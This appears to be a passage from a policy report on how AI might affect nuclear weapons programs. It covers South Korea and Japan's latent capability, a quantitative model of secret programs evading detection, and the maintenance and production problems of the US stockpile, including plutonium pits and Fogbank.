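South Korea came closer than Japan. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country, and President Park Chung-hee, who feared the rest would follow, started secret work on a bomb. France agreed to sell him a reprocessing plant. After India's nuclear test in 1974, American officials looked more closely at other countries' purchases and discovered his program. They threatened the military alliance and the loans South Korea needed for its next power reactor. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and canceled the French plant in January 1976. Some related research continued until about the time of Park's assassination in 1979.

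Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) offers a general explanation for cases like this. A nuclear energy program gives a country trained people and useful technology, but it also attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and makes sanctions more painful, because the country comes to depend on imported reactors, fuel and credit. Miller found that states with energy programs were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did.

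The episode shows how much power Washington had over South Korea. It is weaker evidence about the skill of Park's scientists, because his program ended before they had to prove they could build a weapon.

In August 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The government had not reported either experiment and said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA called the failure to report a matter of serious concern, but it found no sign that the experiments had continued, and its board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. A few months before the admission, South Korea had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection powers and which Saudi Arabia refuses. Those powers probably helped expose the experiments, though the plutonium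 work had stayed hidden for 22 years.

### Opinion polls and the talks with Washington

Most South Koreans now say they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In an essay for Sukin and Mukherjee's collection, Do Young Lee cites three polls from 2024 that put support at 66%, 71% and 73%. In one of them, only 39% believed the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea if North Korea could strike the American mainland. A 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research institute in Seoul, found 76% in favor.

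Support for nuclear weapons is lower among South Koreans who would have to manage the consequences than in polls of the public. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, surveyed South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders in 2024, about a third supported nuclear weapons and just over half did not. President Lee Jae Myung has said that his country has no plans to develop them, according to *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, a study by the Russian think tank PIR Center. The study still calls South Korea one of the most likely next nuclear powers.

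Lee's government is seeking nuclear-powered submarines and the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian use, both of which would bring South Korea closer to having the means to build nuclear weapons. In November 2025, South Korea and the United States published a joint statement in which the United States backed the submarines and a path toward civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The statement also covered tariff cuts and $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States.

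South Korea has commercial reasons to want enrichment, since it runs more than two dozen power reactors on imported fuel. Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that such supply risks are leading countries to consider enriching their own uranium, and argues that latency, the ability to build a bomb without having done so, does not necessarily mean proliferation. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that members of Congress and analysts in Washington worry the capability could lead to a bomb anyway. Both views can be right, because the same plant could make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a later government could decide to build weapons.

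South Korea plans to build its nuclear-powered submarines at home and buy the fuel from the United States. Its safeguards agreement allows it to take nuclear material out of normal inspection for military uses other than weapons, but only after it makes a special arrangement with the IAEA. In September 2026 South Korea formally told the agency that it wanted to start discussing one, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026).

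Progress with Washington has been slow. Officials held their first formal talks on June 2 and 3, 2026. Later that month, Eliot Kang, a former American official, warned that talk of nuclear arms in South Korea could complicate the negotiations (*Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, Lee, 2026). Presidents Lee and Trump discussed the submarines for part of a 30-minute meeting in September (*Trump reaffirms commitment to dialogue with N. Korea during summit with Lee*, The Korea Times, 2026). But in November, Ji (2026) reported in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* that the security talks had effectively stalled since June because South Korea's investments were late, and that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had added another obstacle. Ten days later, the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported that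 parliament was moving quickly on a submarine law while the talks on fuel stood still.

### How long a weapon would take

Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon run from almost no time to several years. In 2016 Joe Biden, then US vice president, said Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight". In 2006 the newspaper Sankei reported on a Japanese government document that gave an estimate of three to five years to build a prototype. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, says only that Japan could do it quickly.

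Suh Kune-yull, a nuclear engineering professor in Seoul, estimated in 2017 that South Korea could build a nuclear weapon in six months. In April 2023, two days after reaffirming the country's treaty commitments in a joint declaration with the United States, then-president Yoon Suk Yeol said it could take less than a year. But South Korea has no enrichment or reprocessing plants, and PIR Center considers fissile material the main obstacle. The six-month estimate depends on South Korea obtaining that material very quickly, which is hard to reconcile with Japan's experience at Rokkasho.

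The people who make these estimates also have reasons to slant them. Biden was recounting how he had used the prospect of a Japanese bomb to press China's leader to restrain North Korea. Yoon was telling voters that he had an alternative to relying on Washington. The Japanese document is more believable because it was apparently written for internal use, though it is now 20 years old.

Breakout time dominated the argument about Iran, but it is of little use for Japan. Iran's had fallen to days by 2025, which alarmed governments. Japan's is close to zero because it already has separated plutonium, yet few governments worry about it, because they expect Japan not to try to build a weapon.

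### What sets the time

| Constraint | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision | Government and most of the public oppose a bomb | Most of the public supports one; the government does not |
| Treaty duties | A withdrawing state must give three months' notice | The same |
| American alliance | Depends on US protection and on US consent to its fuel plans | Depends on US protection and needs US consent to enrich or reprocess |
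| Inspection | Full safeguards and the Additional Protocol | The same |
| Suitable plants | Enrichment plant working, reprocessing plant unfinished | None |

AI can do little about most of these constraints. It cannot shorten a treaty's notice period or persuade Congress to approve a fuel agreement. It might help South Korean engineers design a plant sooner, but the country would still have to get permission, build it and learn to run it.

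The alliance with the United States is probably the strongest constraint and the one most likely to change. Washington stopped South Korea's weapons program in the 1970s because it was willing to threaten an ally. As a candidate in 2016, Trump said he might accept Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons. If an American government took that view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would lose its main enforcer in both countries, and plants and technical skill would for the first time determine how quickly either could build a weapon.

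### A model of evasion and detection

Allison and Herzog's model of concealment and detection gives the most explicit estimate available of how AI might change a secret program's odds of escaping notice. Its numbers are plausible guesses, not a forecast, but working through the model shows what AI's effect depends on.

The model starts with an index, which is the capability of states to evade detection minus the capability of everyone else to detect them. With the starting scores of 20 and 50, the index begins at −30. Evasion then rises toward a ceiling of 120, because even excellent software cannot remove the need for plants and materials. After t years its score is:

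120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g depends on how fast AI progresses. Allison and Herzog use 0.23, 0.33 and 1.19 for slow, medium and fast progress, based on capabilities that double every 36, 25 and 7 months. Detection improves in two jumps, by 5 points after three years and by another 4 after seven.

The index determines the chance that other governments or inspectors detect an attempt:

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

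If evasion and detection are level, the chance is 55%. If evasion is 10 points behind, it is about 98%, and if evasion is 10 points ahead, it is about 12%. It never falls below 10%, since there is always some chance of a leak or a lucky discovery. (The article also prints a simpler version with the sign reversed, which would make detection more likely as evasion improved.)

The model's last input is how often states try to build nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. They get this rate by giving each of roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to make fissile material but have no weapons a 0.5% chance of starting a secret program in any year. The model therefore assumes from the outset that attempts will come from latent states like Japan.

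| AI progress | Evasion overtakes detection after | Chance of at least one undetected program in ten years | If states also become bolder | If they become bolder and detection improves sharply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.3 years | 16% | 16% | under 1% |
| Medium | 4.4 years | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Fast | 1.1 years | 33% | 76% | 59% |

A simple calculation nearly reproduces the third column. Almost every attempt fails before evasion overtakes detection, and almost 90% go undetected afterward. With fast AI progress, evasion is ahead for 8.9 of the ten years. At 0.05 attempts per year, that gives 8.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.4 undetected attempts per decade, or a 33% chance of at least one if attempts are independent.

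If evasion were ahead of detection from the first day, the shortcut would give 0.45 undetected attempts over ten years, or a 36% chance of at least one. No improvement in AI's ability to hide programs can raise the risk above that level while states try only once every 20 years.

The jump to 76% comes from assuming that states notice secret programs have become safer and attempt them more often, at as much as four times the original rate. Allison and Herzog meant this to represent two or three more countries deciding to try. They report that the size of this increase affects the results more than almost anything else in the model, and they had no precedent for estimating it.

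The paper also uses history to support its base rate of 0.05. It counts four secret efforts discovered since 1991 that went beyond basic research, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but leaves out Libya. Two of the four began before 1991, and the other two, spread over 34 years, give a rate of about 0.06 a year. But none of these countries was the kind of advanced latent state the assumption describes. At a combined rate of 0.05 a year, the ten advanced states should have made 1.7 attempts since 1991, and none has come to light. That could easily be luck, since the chance of no attempts at that rate is about 18%. It could also mean that states like Japan are less tempted than the model assumes and that the danger lies with other states.

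The model also simplifies by giving every state the same 0.5% chance of trying to build a weapon. A South Korean government under public pressure and unsure of its ally is surely more likely to try than a Dutch one. The model fits a state that must build hidden plants better than it fits Japan, whose known plutonium is under inspection.

### Why a few months might matter

The model covers how well a state hides its work but not how fast it finishes, and speed is the more obvious benefit of AI in Japan and South Korea. Neither country has a failing weapons program for AI to rescue, so at most AI could speed up a future one.

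In the earlier example, AI shortens a two-year program by 16%, which saves less than four months. That looks small, and it would hardly sway a government making a decision that will shape its security for decades.

A shorter program might matter much more to other governments. Suppose they discover the program after a year. Without AI, they have 12 months to respond before the weapon is ready. With AI, they have a little over eight, so shortening the program by 16% reduces their warning time by almost a third. If they need ten months to agree on a response and persuade the state to stop, AI would make them too late. South Korea canceled the French plant about nine months after joining the treaty, and American pressure had begun before it joined.

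How much warning outsiders lose depends on which part of the program AI speeds up. If it speeds up only the work done before outsiders can see anything, they discover the program earlier and have as much warning as before. If it speeds up the final stage, they lose a month of warning for every month the state saves. The second case is more worrying because weaponization is harder to observe than the production of fissile material. It also matters most for Japan, which has already produced the material.

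The IAEA bases its inspection schedules on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. If AI made converting the material substantially faster, the agency would have to inspect more often or accept less warning, and its budget is already too small for its workload.

The main warning of a weapons program in Japan or South Korea would probably be political, because both are democracies with a free press. A Japanese government would have to abandon its 1967 non-nuclear principles, and a South Korean one would probably argue in public for months about the Non-Proliferation Treaty before acting. AI would not shorten that debate. This is a good reason to worry less about these two countries than about closed states, but it assumes that a government would announce its intentions. South Korea's Park Chung-hee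 kept his weapons program secret, although he was a dictator and his American allies still found out.

The speed of a program could also make a government more or less likely to decide to build a weapon. A government that believes it could build one in a year can wait for a clearer threat, while one that needs three years may feel that it has to start now. AI could therefore make it easier to stay without a bomb. But in a crisis, the same speed makes building one a realistic option. If a South Korean president expected American troops to leave within 20 months, a two-year program would finish too late, but one that AI had shortened to 20 months would finish just in time.

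Some evidence suggests that latency is useful in itself. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants but no weapons were nearly 40% less likely to become targets of military threats or attacks, though they warn that the link may not be causal. Fuhrmann argues that such a country gains leverage only if it can make fissile material, has much at stake and can reassure others that it is not already building a bomb. AI makes the implied threat more believable by shortening the time to a weapon, but it also makes reassurance harder because a rival such as China would be less confident of detecting a program in time.

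### Whether skill was ever the obstacle

The main objection is that Japan and South Korea never lacked skill. They have thousands of nuclear engineers, and they gave up or never began weapons programs for political reasons. If so, they have no shortage of expertise for extra research help to relieve. Making a bomb look simpler should not tempt them much either, because complexity did not deter them.

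The objection is largely right about the present, but running reactors and making weapons require different skills. Engineers who run power reactors do not know how to make weapons, and no one in either country has openly practiced weaponization. A new program would have to learn it, and AI might help with that more than it would elsewhere. Montgomery's doubts about whether states can adopt new technologies apply least to countries that already build advanced chips, ships and reactors.

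AI might also reduce the number of people who have to know about a program. In a democracy, each scientist involved might object or talk to a journalist, so a program with a smaller team would be easier to keep secret. But a smaller team would not help hide a new plant in South Korea or account for missing plutonium to inspectors in Japan.

In the earlier invented example, perfect skill raised a strong state's chance of success by about 8.6 percentage points, from 77%, but that gain counts only if the state tries. At Allison and Herzog's rate of 0.5% a year, a latent state has about a 5% chance of trying within a decade, so by a rough calculation, perfect skill raises its overall chance of getting a bomb by only 0.4 points. Doubling its yearly chance of trying, with no change in skill, would raise the overall chance by about 3.6 points, nearly nine times as much. An American decision to bring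 its troops home could easily have an effect that large.

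## The United States and other mature arsenals: keeping skill alive without testing

The United States decided to build nuclear weapons more than 80 years ago, a decision Japan and South Korea have not made. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the US military stockpile held about 3,700 warheads in early 2025. AI might help the United States keep old weapons reliable, design new ones or build more. Its weapons laboratories have been running OpenAI's models on a classified computer since 2025.

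### Upkeep since the last test

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Nearly all its weapons are updated versions of older designs, and their parts age. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons, relies on three laboratories to maintain them: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their staff inspect a sample of weapons every year, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulate nuclear explosions on supercomputers. The laboratory directors then report on whether the arsenal is still safe and reliable. Since the 1990s, they have repeatedly concluded that nuclear tests are not needed.

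In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume, but his energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

The workload is growing. The Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress for 28.8% more money for 2026 to run seven warhead programs at once and restore its ability to make weapons and their parts. Meanwhile, the people who learned their trade through testing are leaving. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test turned 64 in 2026.

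### Skill that designers could not write down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that this kind of skill can disappear. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent nuclear weapons, even if they had all the documents.

They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, covering only unclassified matters, as described in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The designers said that even the best computer programs left out part of what happens in a real weapon, so someone experienced had to judge when to trust them. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.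 Another had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

History provides more evidence. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. It grew partly because it had taken on an extra job, but mostly because its founders had underestimated how much they would have to learn by doing. Livermore, founded in 1952, had access to Los Alamos's written knowledge, but few of its people had ever designed a weapon. Its first tests failed, partly because it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

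The most relevant episode for AI is the three-year voluntary testing pause that began in 1958. Designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially after some senior colleagues left. One designer recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how aging affected some weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that their interviewees had an interest in the argument. Some of the testimony came from people trying to prevent a test ban, and members of a small elite may exaggerate how hard they are to replace. American designers had also worked mostly on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and simpler ones need less judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that anyone starting again would know the task was possible, which early designers did not, and that related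 industries could supply some of the lost skill.

The laboratories still say they can vouch for their weapons, but they have kept doing the work since 1992, so their experience does not test the claim that the skill could be lost if everyone stopped. For most of this period, they also had people with testing experience to train newcomers. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a complete loss might take about two generations without any design or production.

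Even a complete loss of design skill would not dismantle an arsenal. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also includes materials, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

### How a factory lost a recipe

Production workers can lose skills too, and the best-known example is a classified material code-named Fogbank. The United States made it in the 1980s for a submarine-launched warhead. When NNSA needed more Fogbank to refurbish those warheads, the agency no longer knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in March 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the program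 by at least a year.

Better records would have helped, but they would still have been incomplete, because scientists at Los Alamos later concluded that the original workers had not known everything their success depended on. Management was also at fault. GAO found that NNSA had recognized the risk early and made a plan to address it, but had not followed it.

Today's AI could have searched the surviving documents and helped the new staff plan their work, but it could not have found facts that nobody had recorded. It would have been more useful in the 1980s, when the experienced workers were still there and it could have questioned them until the gaps in their explanations became obvious.

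The United States eventually relearned how to make Fogbank. NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (November 2026) announced that the country could again produce another specialized weapons material. A rich state with working laboratories can recover from such losses, although it may take years.

### Too few plutonium pits

The best-documented shortage in the American arsenal today is of manufacturing plants. During the Cold War, the United States made thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of thermonuclear weapons, mostly at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. Production there stopped after a federal raid in 1989 over environmental violations, and the United States has been trying to restore large-scale production ever since.

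The Washington Times (2025) reported that a law required Los Alamos to make at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. NNSA would not say whether Los Alamos had met the requirement, because the answer is classified. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Juicing the nuclear weapons complex* (2026), a critical blog post, put recent output at about ten pits in a year.

The targets have kept rising anyway. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) reports that David Beck, a senior NNSA official, wrote in a February 2026 memo that Los Alamos should be making 60 pits a year by the end of 2028. A second plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, will not produce any until 2035. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that national policy is still 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River, but that a draft study from April 2026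 considers as many as 80 at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River.

| Rate | Pits a year | Years to make 3,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent output, by the blog's estimate | about 10 | 370 |
| Legal requirement for fiscal 2026 | 30 | 123 |
| Memo's target for Los Alamos | 60 | 62 |
| National policy, both sites | 80 | 46 |
| Largest option in the draft study | 205 | 18 |

The last column shows how slowly the United States could replace every warhead's pit. It would not need a new pit for every warhead, though, because it has thousands of old pits in storage and could reuse some of them.

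It may not need to hurry either. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that NNSA is cutting safety corners and avoiding financial oversight to solve a problem that doesn't exist. It cites a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which found that plutonium in the stockpile is aging slowly and that this does not cast doubt on the weapons' current performance. NNSA at first withheld even the unclassified summary. But the agency also wants new pits for new warhead types, and the study does not settle whether the country needs those.

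GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reviewed 28 major NNSA construction projects, which together will cost more than $30 billion. Projects already under way were $4.8 billion over budget in June 2025, up from $2.1 billion in 2023, and their combined delays had grown from 9 years to 30. Two buildings at a single uranium plant in Tennessee accounted for about 80% of the extra cost, so the average project is doing much better than the totals suggest. But seven other projects had exceeded, or were expected to exceed, their original budgets by more than 20%.

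That uranium plant is meant to replace an 80-year-old building. In 2018 NNSA estimated it would cost $6.5 billion and be fully working by 2026. By September 2025 it was nearly $4 billion over budget and eight years behind schedule (GAO 2025).

GAO found that the overruns often came from poor project management by contractors, poor performance by suppliers or subcontractors, or rising costs. In 2020 GAO recommended a single master schedule for all plutonium work. NNSA still had not fully acted on this by December 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). As of April 2026 NNSA also had no proper estimate of the lifetime cost of pit production (GAO).

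Official overrun figures can understate cost growth, because they count from a project's first approved budget and miss any earlier growth in the estimates. In 2021 NNSA expected the Savannah River pit plant to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reported in October that the budget for the main building alone is now $23.5 billion. The official overrun for that building will count only costs above that figure.

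Staffing matters too. The February memo, which the Los Alamos Study Group quotes, calls for more operating time at the Los Alamos plant and for its staff to be available more of the time. But hiring more workers would not let Savannah River produce pits before its plant is built. Anything that needs new pits is therefore limited mainly by plants, which are late in large part because of poor project management.

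Some production finishes ahead of schedule. In September, NNSA (2026) said that its Tennessee factory had finished a run of components for a new version of the B61 bomb seven months early. NNSA can work quickly when it already has the equipment and people, but it has trouble building or restoring them when they are missing.

### What the laboratories do with AI

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer. By that August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network, and researchers from all three weapons laboratories could use it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratories therefore have a leading commercial model running alongside decades of secret test data, a combination no newcomer could get.

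On November 24, 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) described it as a $320 million initiative meant to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. By July, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) put it at $5 billion. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects, in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Much of the work is therefore not about weapons.

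NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, wants to use Genesis to improve warheads and produce them faster. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) also calls for new weapons beyond those already planned, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. In July, NNSA also announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). They will add computing power but are not evidence of better or cheaper weapons.

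The most concrete result so far is Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) said in June that the laboratories had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to develop it 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. They dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful tests in May.

This is an achievement, but it is weak evidence about warheads. Aires Tide is a one-off test vehicle that doesn't have to survive decades in storage. NNSA made the comparison itself, and because it combines three technologies, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from AI. A showcase project's team is also likely to get quick decisions and little interference, like the small company teams Mollick described.

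A sevenfold speedup in one part of a program can have little or no effect on the total time. Suppose a new warhead takes ten years, design and analysis make up a fifth of the critical path, and AI makes that fifth seven times as fast. That would shorten the program by 1.7 years, but the warhead would not be finished any sooner if it had to wait for a plant that was eight years late.

Scientists at Los Alamos sound fairly relaxed about AI. When Vox visited in January 2026, they said it was changing how they worked and approaching hard problems in unexpected ways. Alex Scheinker, who uses it to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator, described it as "just more math". These are impressions, and nobody has published a measurement of whether AI has made the arsenal cheaper to maintain or more reliable. NNSA officials told GAO that they had not updated their overall assessment of the research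 facilities they will need, although new technologies such as AI could change the priorities.

### China, Russia and Britain

The other established arsenals share some of these problems, but less information about them is public.

The Stockholm institute estimates that China had at least 600 warheads in early 2025, about 100 more than a year earlier. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that production had slowed but that it still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A growing arsenal keeps designers and factory workers in practice, which helps China avoid losing manufacturing knowledge as the United States did with Fogbank. China's AI companies are only months behind the American leaders. But China stopped testing in 1996 after 45 explosions, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so a specialized Chinese model would have much less test data to learn from. China may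 gain more than the United States from help with new designs, because its forces are changing faster. To keep adding warheads for long, it will probably still need more fissile material, which depends on production plants.

Russia inherited the results of 715 Soviet tests. American officials have long said that it kept its warhead factories running after the Cold War and regularly remakes old weapons instead of extending their service lives. If so, it has less need than the United States to restore lost production skills, and AI would help it less with production. Sanctions limit its supply of advanced chips, but it can still download capable models.

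Britain has a small arsenal of about 225 warheads and has carried out 45 tests, many of them jointly with the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted in 1995 that the warhead Britain was then introducing would probably be its last for at least a generation. They were roughly right, since Britain announced a replacement in 2020. Most of the people now working on the new warhead have never seen a test. Even with a small arsenal, Britain still has to build nuclear facilities, and its National Audit Office reported in 2020 that three of these projects, including one for assembling warheads, were £1.35 billion over budget and up to six years late.

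### What would improve

AI might make upkeep cheaper, increase confidence in the weapons, produce new designs or speed up expansion. Plants do not limit these four equally.

Upkeep involves a lot of analysis and paperwork, which AI already handles well in other industries, so some savings seem likely. They are limited because replacing worn parts requires factories, and building those involves more money than better office productivity could easily save. AI might help with construction too, for example by drafting the master schedule that GAO has wanted since 2020. But a schedule works only if contractors and officials agree to follow it, and six years of delay suggest that drafting was not the main obstacle.

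Production plants hardly limit confidence in these arsenals. The best argument for AI here is that it might learn what designers couldn't write down. A modern model can learn from enough examples without being told the rules, so one trained on decades of reviews by experienced designers could pick up some of their judgment. This would partly answer MacKenzie and Spinardi. But judgment has to be checked against results, and the United States has not conducted a test explosion since 1992. A model could become very good at predicting what those designers would have said without anyone knowing whether they would have been right.

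AI could also repeat the mistake of 1958. If a model is trained on the same test records and simulations that the designers use, its agreement with them is not an independent check. In 1993 a senior figure at Los Alamos warned that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". AI that produces a confident case for any design could make this problem worse, while AI used to look for errors in the designers' arguments could make them more careful. The outcome depends on whether managers reward people for finding problems.

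AI could matter soonest for new designs. Even today's slow plants could make the few dozen pits needed for a small deployment of a new weapon. The greater obstacle would be trust, because military leaders who doubted a weapon that had never been tested might press for a return to testing. If the United States resumed testing, China would probably test too, and because it has only 45 past tests to draw on, it could learn more from each new one than the United States would.

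Large-scale expansion of an arsenal depends most on production plants. At 30 pits a year, ten years of full production yields 300, which is 8% of the current U.S. stockpile, and better designs do not change that number. The quickest way to expand the deployed force is to put stored warheads back on missiles and bombers, which requires neither new pits nor AI. The United States and Russia each have hundreds of warheads they could return to service this way. New START, the last treaty limiting how many warheads the two countries deploy, expired in February 2026.

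### Whether growth is the main danger

Some critics of the weapons programs worry more about AI in existing arsenals than about new nuclear states. Hymans noted that advanced states have always had the most capacity to do harm. The specialists surveyed by Bajema and Zarka expected AI to help most where expertise and resources already exist. The United States has both, along with secret data and a government that wants results quickly. Spaulding and Asplund warn that the push to produce plutonium pits itself risks nuclear instability.

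Williams rejects the comparison with the Cold War, saying the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China but not an arms race. In his view, rivals will see less point in introducing a new kind of weapon if the United States can quickly answer it with one of its own. He also separates designing weapons from deciding to use them, a decision he says remains the president's alone.

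His argument works only if rivals believe that the United States will wait for them to move first. A Chinese planner who reads that NNSA wants new weapons beyond its current plans could just as reasonably conclude that China should hurry, because an outsider can't distinguish the ability to respond quickly from the ability to get ahead.

Another criticism is that more weapons may add little danger to arsenals that could already destroy whole countries. An American stockpile of 4,000 warheads is not obviously much more dangerous than one of 3,700, whereas a first bomb in a new state forces every neighbor to reconsider its own security. But even a small change in the risk from large arsenals can matter a great deal. Suppose a war between major nuclear powers would kill 100 times as many people as one involving a new nuclear state. Raising the yearly chance of the larger war by 0.01 percentage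 points would do as much expected harm as raising the chance of the smaller one by a full point. Nobody can measure a change of 0.01 points, so neither side can prove its case this way.

The kind of weapon and how fast it arrives probably matter more to stability than the total number. A few new weapons that a rival sees as suited to a surprise attack could do more damage than hundreds of replacements for old ones, and production capacity limits such small additions least. A large buildup would take much longer. Even at its target of 60 pits a year, which it is far from reaching, Los Alamos would need five years to make 300. Other governments would have time to notice and negotiate, even if design work became faster.
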